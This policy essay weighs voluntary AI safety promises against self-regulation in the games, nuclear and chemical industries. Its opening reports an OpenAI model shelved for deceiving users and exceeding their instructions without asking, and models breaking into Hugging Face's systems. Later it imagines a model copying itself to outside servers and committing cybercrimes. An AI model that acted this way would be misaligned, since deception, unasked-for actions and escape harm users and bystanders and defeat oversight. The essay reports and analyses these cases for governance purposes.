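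Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown levels of deception that the company considered high, and that it went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Each fault makes the other worse, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misleads people about it is hard to correct. Some news reports, such as Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

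OpenAI's own documents from that summer show it had already accepted delays for similar reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, announced stronger monitoring and security after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company also had early evidence that Astra might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

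The cancellation does not look like a publicity exercise, because OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and a company that wanted publicity would probably have announced it itself. The timing could still raise suspicion, since OpenAI signed the September accord at the White House the day after it confirmed the cancellation.

The decision also cost OpenAI less revenue than it might seem. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so its customers already had new products. Businesses also don't want to buy an agent that deceives them and opens applications without permission, so withholding the model was partly ordinary quality control. A harder test would be a model that its users love but that endangers other people, for instance by helping a few users make a pathogen. Claude Mythos Preview came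 closer to that test, because many customers would have paid for its skill at finding security flaws.

OpenAI's rules also leave safety decisions with the people responsible for its revenue. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

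His objection matters because outsiders hear mainly about decisions that favour safety. A company that cancels a model can explain why and earn some public trust, but it has little reason to disclose that its leaders overruled their safety staff to release one. One well-publicised cancellation therefore cannot show how often OpenAI puts safety first. An auditor would need to see the safety group's recommendation for every model, including those OpenAI released.

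## Whether voluntary promises last without the threat of law

Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models in 2026 when no law required it, but their safety promises go back only to 2023. The games industry has kept its promise to rate its products since 1994. It made that promise because senators were threatening to create a federal ratings commission. The threat later weakened, and the Supreme Court removed most of it in 2011, so readers can check whether the industry kept its promise after the threat faded.

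### The hearings of 1993 and 1994

In 1993 Sega and Nintendo were competing in the American console market and had no common rating system. Sega set up its own ratings council that June, with labels for general audiences, players 13 and over, and players 17 and over. Nintendo had no ratings, but it controlled the manufacture of cartridges for its console and rejected games it thought unsuitable for families.

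*Mortal Kombat*, a gory fighting game that used images of real actors, reached Nintendo's and Sega's consoles in September. Nintendo made the publisher replace the blood with grey sweat and tone down the killings. Sega gave its version the 13-and-over label, and players could restore the blood with a widely published cheat code. Sega's version sold five times as many copies. Nintendo had therefore lost sales by showing restraint that its rival did not. Anthropic described the same problem when it dropped its promise to pause.

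Senator Joe Lieberman heard about *Mortal Kombat* from a former chief of staff, whose son had asked for a copy. He would have liked to ban violent games, but he expected a ban to violate constitutional free speech protections, so he asked for ratings instead. He and Senator Herb Kohl led the first hearing on 9 December 1993. A few hours before it began, the industry announced that it would develop a common rating system. Nintendo and Sega spent much of the hearing blaming each other. Howard Lincoln of Nintendo mentioned his company's cuts to *Mortal Kombat*, and Bill White of Sega showed a tape of violent games for Nintendo's console. Kohl warned them that Congress would deal with ratings if they didn't.

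In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a five-member commission, appointed by the president, to work out ratings with the industry. He said he meant the bill to push the companies into acting, and that he would drop it if they agreed on a system. At the second hearing, on 4 March, Jack Heistand of Electronic Arts reported that seven companies with about 60 per cent of the American market had committed to a ratings board. Walmart, Toys "R" Us and the games chain Babbage's agreed to stock only rated games. Lieberman kept his bill on the agenda until the board existed.

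Sega offered its own ratings as a starting point, but Nintendo refused to use anything its main competitor had made. The industry's new trade association designed a separate system with advice from parents and educators. It presented the ESRB to Congress in July 1994, and the board opened on 13 September, nine months after the first hearing.

The threat worked quickly because it was specific and the companies could remove it at fairly low cost. They did little more than the senators had asked. With ratings in place, Nintendo released *Mortal Kombat II* uncut, and this time its version outsold Sega's. Lieberman complained in 1997 that ratings had not stopped companies from making very violent games, although 20 years later he praised the system as better than the one for films. At the time of the second hearing, shops had not decided whether to refuse to sell adult games to children, so they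 were not breaking a promise from 1994 when they readily sold Mature games to teenagers in the FTC's first undercover round.

### How the threat faded

Congress returned to the subject in late 2005, after the Hot Coffee scandal, when Senators Hillary Clinton, Lieberman and Evan Bayh proposed the Family Entertainment Protection Act. The bill would have punished store managers for selling a Mature or Adults Only game to anyone under 17. The penalty would have been $1,000 or 100 hours of community service for a first offence, and $5,000 or 500 hours for each later one. Managers could have defended themselves by showing that their store had a system for enforcing the ratings. The bill also provided for a yearly independent review of the ESRB's ratings and yearly undercover checks by the FTC. It expired in committee.

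California, Illinois and Michigan passed their own laws in 2005, and the courts struck down all three. California's law banned the sale of violent games to under-18s, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, and required a special label on the box. A federal judge suspended it in December 2005, before it took effect, and the state spent more than five years defending it in court.

The Supreme Court ruled against California in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* on 27 June 2011, by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that the First Amendment protects games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, much as books and plays do. California's law restricted speech because of its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, the strictest constitutional test. This required the state to prove that the law addressed a compelling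 problem and restricted no more speech than necessary. The majority found no convincing proof that violent games harm children. It also thought that the ESRB and the shops already gave parents most of the control they wanted, and that closing the remaining "modest gap" could hardly be a compelling interest. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, considered the gap larger, citing the FTC's finding that a fifth of teenagers could still buy a Mature game, and about half could at one national chain.

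Only five justices supported Scalia's reasoning. Samuel Alito and John Roberts voted to strike down California's law because its definition of a violent game was too vague, but they wanted to leave legislators room to try again. Justice Elena Kagan, one of the five, said in 2014 that she was still unsure the Court had been right. In theory, another state could have tried a narrower law, but California had to pay about $1.3 million of the industry's legal costs, which gave other states a good reason not to.

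In the FTC's last round of test purchases, in spring 2012, 13 per cent of teenagers managed to buy a Mature game, the same share as in the round before *Brown*. If fear of laws against such sales had kept cashiers strict, the share should have risen after the decision.

This is encouraging for supporters of self-regulation, but a weak test. The last round took place less than a year after the decision, and shops had little reason to remove the register prompts they had installed. The survey's margin of error could also have hidden a small rise. Sales of the other products in the survey fell over the same period, so games did slightly worse by comparison, though they had less room to improve. The FTC published no later rounds that might have revealed a slower decline.

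The years before *Brown* are more informative. From December 2005 retailers could see judges blocking one state law after another, yet between that winter and 2011 the share of teenage test shoppers who managed to buy a game fell by more than two thirds. Shops evidently became stricter without a law that was likely to survive in court, but the FTC was still sending the teenagers into their stores and publishing the results by chain.

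### Inspection matters more than threats

Research on pollution supports this distinction between watching companies and threatening them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out under what conditions plants that promised to police themselves actually improved. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also much less likely to follow through.

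Managers who choose a policy freely are more likely to believe in it than those who promise it only to avoid a penalty, who may lose interest once the danger has passed. Close inspection of competitors probably helps because it reassures managers of careful plants that others cannot save money by cheating. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reports Short's suggestion that activists can also do some of the watching, as "another set of eyeballs".

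The ESRB seems to be an exception, since the industry founded it under an explicit threat and it has lasted for three decades, but more than the memory of the hearings sustained it. Console makers and shops would not handle unrated games, and the FTC tested the shops for 12 years. A threat that works well to start a scheme can still do little to keep it honest.

Every plant Short and Toffel studied had legal duties under the Clean Air Act, and inspectors could start proceedings that led to penalties. Even the plants that made promises freely, with no specific threat at that moment, were subject to the law. The results therefore do not show that promises work without law, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Most AI safety promises have had much less legal backing.

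*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution on average, and that regulators then inspected them less. Plants with clean records clearly improved, but there was no evidence that plants with bad records did. A regulator who eases supervision because a company has promised to police itself may therefore be rewarding a company that has not improved. AI developers have short records, which makes it hard to tell which of them have earned lighter supervision.

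### What *Brown* means for AI laws

The closer an AI rule comes to controlling what a chatbot may say, the more *Brown* helps a developer challenge it. A ban on chatbots writing violent stories for teenagers would closely resemble California's law, but a court would first have to decide whether a model's output counts as speech. The Court didn't address that question in *Brown*, because people wrote the games in the case.

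A duty to test a model for hacking ability, or to protect its files from thieves, has much less to do with ideas, so courts would probably apply a more lenient standard. Even under strict scrutiny, the government would have better evidence than California, which relied on disputed psychological studies. A lawyer defending an AI law could describe how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Laws that make developers publish information are more open to First Amendment challenge. In the *Brown* litigation, a federal appeals court also rejected California's labeling requirement for violent games. It reasoned that a state can make a company print uncontroversial facts about its product but not the state's own disputed opinion, and that whether a game counts as "violent" is an opinion. A law requiring developers to describe a model as a catastrophic risk would therefore be easier to attack than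 one requiring them to report the facts of a break-in within 72 hours.

In a case about speech, an AI company could also copy the games industry's argument that self-regulation made a law unnecessary, and point to the planned standards authority. But the games industry could support that argument with a decade of undercover tests by a government agency, and the AI companies have no similar evidence.

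### Britain gives the labels legal force

In July 2012, a year after *Brown*, Britain did the opposite and made it a criminal offence for a shop to sell a game to a child younger than its PEGI label of 12, 16 or 18. Until then, Britain had two sets of labels. The British Board of Film Classification rated games with the most extreme content, and shops had to obey those ratings by law. Most other games had PEGI labels, which were voluntary. A 2008 government review by the psychologist Tanya Byron found that the two systems confused parents and that parents often did not take game ratings seriously. The government later chose PEGI as the single system.

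The Games Rating Authority, which decides on those labels, answers to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. The film board still handles games with strong pornographic content. The authority began in 1989 as the Video Standards Council, after the home secretary, Douglas Hurd, raised concerns about how well shops were obeying the law on videos. It began rating games under the industry's voluntary scheme in 1994.

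Britain kept the industry's criteria and the people who applied them, but changed the consequences for shops that ignored the ratings. This was much less disruptive than creating a new regulator. It also lets PEGI change what British shops may legally sell to children. When PEGI decided in 2026 that new games with loot boxes should normally be rated 16, the criminal law applied to those games too, without a vote in Parliament. A ministry that gives an AI standards body this kind of influence would want a right to object to its decisions.

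The FTC's figures cover only American shops, so they cannot show whether the British law prevents more sales. Under Britain's voluntary approach to loot boxes, most of the top-earning phone games that sold them did not follow the industry's principles, even though legislation remained possible.

### The promises of 2023

The AI companies' promises to the Biden White House are a more direct test. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

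Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363, about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

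The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes guidance on keeping such promises, but its members are also mostly large companies with the staff to keep them.

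| What the company had promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

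Companies did best where a promise also suited their business. All developers want customers to know what their models can do, so they would probably have reported on capabilities anyway. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. But half of the companies made no models that produced either, and received the points automatically. The eight that did still averaged 84 per cent.

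Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. This promise matters a great deal for safety because a thief who copies the files can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It is also among the hardest for outsiders to check.

Some of the low scores may be unfair. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues accept that secrecy about security can be justified, but note that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security questions. Nvidia and several others signed promises about model weights although building models was not their main business.

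The method can also be too generous. A company gets its point for a document that describes a policy, whether or not its staff follow the policy. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The wording of the promises was partly to blame, since a promise to "advance privacy" could cover almost anything. The scores also don't measure how much the companies would have done without making the promises. The FTC avoided most of these problems in its shop surveys by having teenagers try to buy products instead of asking retailers for their policies.

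### The promises made at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies made more precise promises at a summit in Seoul, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)). The law firm Freshfields noted that the companies had to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

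Eight of the 20 missed the deadline and had still published no such framework by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing suitable, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The eight companies faced few consequences, although publishing a document is about the easiest promise a company can make and anyone can check whether it has done so.

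Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry, but most developers could have promised a lot more by copying their competitors. A company that took the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

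Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' promises, not their conduct. In the central Seoul pledge, the companies agreed to stop if they could not control a risk. But under most of their frameworks, the developer only "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", so a company can release a dangerous model without breaking its own rules.

Some companies weakened the wording of their promises over time. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's third framework added a provision letting the company consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models. If every developer did this, each could justify lower standards by pointing to the others.

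Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) provides the most systematic evidence of this drift. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Of the changes he traced, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the important changes, someone reading the company's own announcement or list of changes would not have learned about the change and its direction. That figure falls to 30 per cent if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one.

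Zhu's exact percentages need some caution because an AI model did most of the coding and no second person checked it independently. He also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the 75 per cent figure. But his conclusion would hold if the percentages were a few points higher or lower, and it agrees with what Stelling and colleagues found at xAI and Google DeepMind.

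Companies can be more open about changes to their policies. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2 of its policy, so anyone can see each deletion. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. California now requires large developers to justify important changes within 30 days, but Zhu points out that a justification need not list what changed. He recommends requiring a complete list, which would be almost no work for a developer, since it already knows what it has edited, and which outsiders could check.

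### After the federal order and the 2026 elections

Three months after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The commitments stayed in place, but the federal regulation they were supposed to lead to had become much less likely.

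Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before the revocation, so their study is a good baseline, but nobody has repeated it since. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks later in 2025, and Anthropic weakened its own in 2026. One would expect this if the threat of regulation had been supporting the frameworks, but competition could explain it equally well, and some of the original promises may have been impractical. The legal threat also shifted to American states and the European Union, which introduced duties of their own.

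Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared the voluntary commitments with five other ways of overseeing AI or similar technology, using six criteria from political theory. The commitments failed four of the six, including accountability, and no other arrangement failed more than one. These are one analyst's ratings, and a scheme without an outside enforcer is almost bound to fail a test of accountability. Rost credits the companies with sometimes delaying or restricting their own models, but objects that nobody else could have made them do it.

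The prospect of federal law returned in November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. A month after the elections, the signatories of the September accord agreed to their first deadlines. The games companies had likewise announced a rating system in 1993, hours before the first hearing. But the accord came before the elections, and a White House task force negotiated the deadlines, so the elections may have had little to do with them.

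The new Congress can also pressure the companies without passing a law. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas, neither of which needs the president's signature. A committee could demand the safety tests behind each major release and publish what it can without helping attackers. If Short and Toffel's findings about polluting plants apply to AI developers, regular inspection like this would do more than another threat to make them keep their promises.

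## Whether ratings are a fair comparison for dangerous technology

Rating a game is a much smaller task than making an AI model safe. Parents use the label to decide whether their child should have a game, and if the board gets it wrong, a child may see something gruesome before the board corrects the rating. A dangerous AI model can hurt people who never chose to use it, and some of that damage is permanent. Even a perfectly run ratings board could therefore be the wrong thing to copy for AI safety.

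### Customers and bystanders

In his study of insurance, Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. If a business buys an AI coding agent and the agent introduces a bug that shuts down its systems, the victim is a customer, who can respond by switching to another product. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes, most of the victims have never dealt with the developer and can't respond that way.

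Customers can do this only if they know about the risk. The economic models Trout reviews mostly predict that companies take less care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is. A label can give buyers that information, which is why ratings suit games fairly well.

A label doesn't help bystanders, because they aren't buying anything. Buyers have little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to hurt strangers, and a warning would even attract some of them. A ransomware gang, for example, would want a model labeled as unusually good at breaking into hospital networks.

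A label also protects people only in proportion to how many heed it. A parent who checks game ratings protects her own child whatever other parents do. But suppose a warning persuaded 999,000 out of a million people to avoid a model that could help make a pathogen. The other 1,000 would still use it, and if one of them started an epidemic, the people who heeded the warning could catch the disease too.

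Ratings boards can also learn from their mistakes without serious harm in the meantime. The ESRB eventually labelled the loot boxes in *Genshin Impact*, and PEGI relaxed a rule that parents found too strict. The same approach works for many of AI's faults, such as bad tax advice or an offensive picture. But dangers such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen have to be checked for before release, because finding them afterwards may be too late, especially once the model's files are public.

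California defended its law on violent games partly by claiming that the games made children more aggressive. The Supreme Court found the evidence unconvincing. If the evidence had been strong, labels would have been a weak remedy for games too, because a parent who ignored one would have put other people's children at risk.

Coal ash is a case where an industry's voluntary plan failed to protect people living nearby. The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill describes how American electric utilities opposed rules on this toxic waste and followed their own "Action Plan" instead. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash onto nearby land and into rivers. Ratings give customers better information, but better information for electricity customers would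 not have prevented the collapse.

### Chatbots for children

The comparison with games fits best where children use chatbots. The child is the user, a parent can often decide whether to allow the product, and a label could warn that a chatbot flirts or poses as a friend.

California came close to trying this. In 2025 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. Pluribus News reported that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, sponsored the bill, and that lawsuits alleging companion chatbots had encouraged self-harm had added to public concern.

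Under the original California bill, developers would have rated their own products by how likely they were to harm a child and how badly. *New California bill seeks protections for kids interacting with AI systems* lists four levels: low, moderate, high and prohibited. A chatbot that could manipulate a child, create an emotional attachment and simulate companionship would have been prohibited. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a consumer label would have shown the product's risk level, its purpose, how it worked and where its data came from.

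The governor, the Senate and the Assembly would each have appointed three of the nine members of the scheme's Standards Board. The bill's April text, published in ETO AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), placed the board inside a state agency. The plan therefore borrowed the label from the games industry but gave the government control of the standards. It also went further than labelling, since a "prohibited" rating is an order to the developer and leaves parents nothing to decide.

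By September 2025 the ban had become the bill's main provision. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064* (2025) summarises that version as forbidding companies to offer companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots met certain conditions. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1064*, the bill targeted products that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating, and it was vetoed.

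Technology companies had opposed the bill with the games industry's most successful argument. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025), a letter from the technology trade association and its allies, compared the bill to the law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown* and called its definitions vague. The letter also argued that the bill would interfere with children's right to receive information. But *Brown* did not involve any claim that a video game had urged a particular child to hurt herself.

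Common Sense Media also publishes its own risk ratings. In April 2025, after tests with Stanford researchers, it judged AI companions such as Character.AI and Replika an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. That September it rated the child and teenage versions of Google's Gemini high risk. The organisation can publish a rating without the developer's consent, so it can be blunter than an industry-funded board. But developers can launch a chatbot without a rating, and chatbots have no equivalent of the console makers, which require ratings for games.

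In October 2025 Meta announced that the film rating PG-13 would guide what teenagers saw on Instagram and how its AI characters answered them. The Motion Picture Association, which owns the rating, demanded that Meta stop using it, objecting that a board of parents watches each film before rating it, whereas Meta relied heavily on automated filters. Meta replied that it had never claimed the association's approval. PG-13 was a useful description of Meta's aim because parents understand it. But parents also trust the rating because someone outside the studio applies it, and nobody outside Meta had applied it to Instagram or the AI characters.

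A film is also the same every time, while a chatbot can help with homework and then play a jealous girlfriend within an hour. *Can social media companies engage in self-regulation?* (Turner Lee, 2024) discusses a milder version of this problem. Turner Lee wants social media companies to copy the rating systems for films, music and games, but concedes that a single scheme would be a poor fit for platforms as different as LinkedIn and Discord. She proposes shared principles and an independent body that includes government and civil society, in addition to legislation. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes, helped pay for the paper, so the paper's support for new laws carries some weight.

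A board could rate chatbots by posing as a lonely 13-year-old in hundreds of test conversations, publishing how often the chatbot did something harmful, and repeating the tests after every major update. This would help parents choose between ordinary products. But if a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a label is not enough, even when the person harmed is the user, because correcting the chatbot later cannot undo a death.

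### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power is the most impressive example of an industry policing a danger to outsiders. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

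INPO inspects nuclear plants far more closely than the ESRB or PEGI examines games. The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. It observed operators in simulator exercises and, where possible, watched the plant start up or shut down.

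INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president reads out every grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 means the plant must shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that executives return a call from INPO's chief executive immediately.

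A poor INPO grade costs a utility money as well as embarrassing it, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer uses the grades to charge the best sites less. The insurer would also quickly consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO, though none had tried to leave.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs up the nuclear industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The NRC inspects plants itself and can close them, and INPO informs it of serious problems. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported poor safety at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers slept on the job. The owner did too little in response, and the NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

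The industry's safety record improved after Three Mile Island. Reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

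Nuclear utilities also have a financial incentive to operate safely. According to an INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that follows INPO's advice has fewer shutdowns and sells more electricity. An AI developer gains much less from preventing a customer from using its AI to attack strangers, and it may lose sales if the safeguards annoy other customers.

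INPO also keeps its grades secret. This lets executives speak frankly to one another, but people who live beside a plant cannot find out whether it got a 1 or a 4. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. If INPO is too lenient with a plant, residents have to rely on the NRC to notice.

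That protection may be getting weaker. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO in April 2026, but Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Some of the newcomers have never built a reactor and haven't seen what membership does for reliability.

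The NRC planned to inspect plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture and called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right about the established utilities, but they built that culture under a strict regulator, and a start-up outside INPO would get less attention from both INPO and the NRC.

### Responsible Care

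The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent by 1990. The industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part.

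The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets for pollution. Companies chose their own goals, and one could meet the requirement for continual waste reduction by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar design, since each company decides which risks it will accept.

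The best-known test, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the programme's members with other chemical companies. It used the emissions data that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure.

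Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. In one statistical model they also improved more slowly afterwards, but in another, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. Few companies joined or left during the period, which made an effect hard to detect, and King and Lenox warn against concluding that the programme made pollution worse. They are more confident that it did not help. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by almost half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if membership had contributed nothing to it.

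Companies that expect trouble with pollution may be keener to join the programme, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, if Dow Chemical joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant would enter too, for reasons that had little to do with pollution in Louisiana. Their final estimate, published in 2013, was that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Average pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

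The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

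One explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Self-regulation may work better when a failure would also hurt the company, as an emergency shutdown hurts the operator of a nuclear plant. An AI industry body might do well at preventing outages and embarrassing answers, but less well at preventing customers from using a model to harm other people.

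After King and Lenox published their results, the industry replaced the programme's leaders, brought in outside verification and created a system for disciplining members, King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He thought the early signs were good. But two later studies found no significant effect from the outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at accidents at 1,136 plants, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) looked at emissions at 821.

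A likely reason is that certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, not how much its plants emitted. The audits in the September accord could have the same weakness, since each developer starts with its own minimum standards.

Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself". Fishermen who agree to catch less have to leave fish in the sea, but a chemical company can benefit from a better public image without reducing its pollution.

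The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24 per cent reduction in the most serious class of process accidents and a third year of record low employee injury rates. This may be real progress, but without figures for non-members the report cannot show what Responsible Care contributed.

### What AI shares with these industries

AI has some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few leading developers, and Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage all their reputations. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry safety bodies can be useful for AI. In both industries, however, a public regulator could also stop a company from operating. King and Lenox repeat a description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla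 in the closet", and add that regulation limited competition between utilities. AI developers compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

In some ways AI is closer to offshore oil than to nuclear power. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, so engineers from one utility can inspect another's plants without learning many secrets. Drilling methods vary and change, and the oil spill commission heard that companies might not want competitors to see them. The same problem would arise if an OpenAI engineer inspected Anthropic. An AI body would need more inspectors on its permanent staff and would have to pay them well, as INPO does by matching the nuclear industry's salaries.

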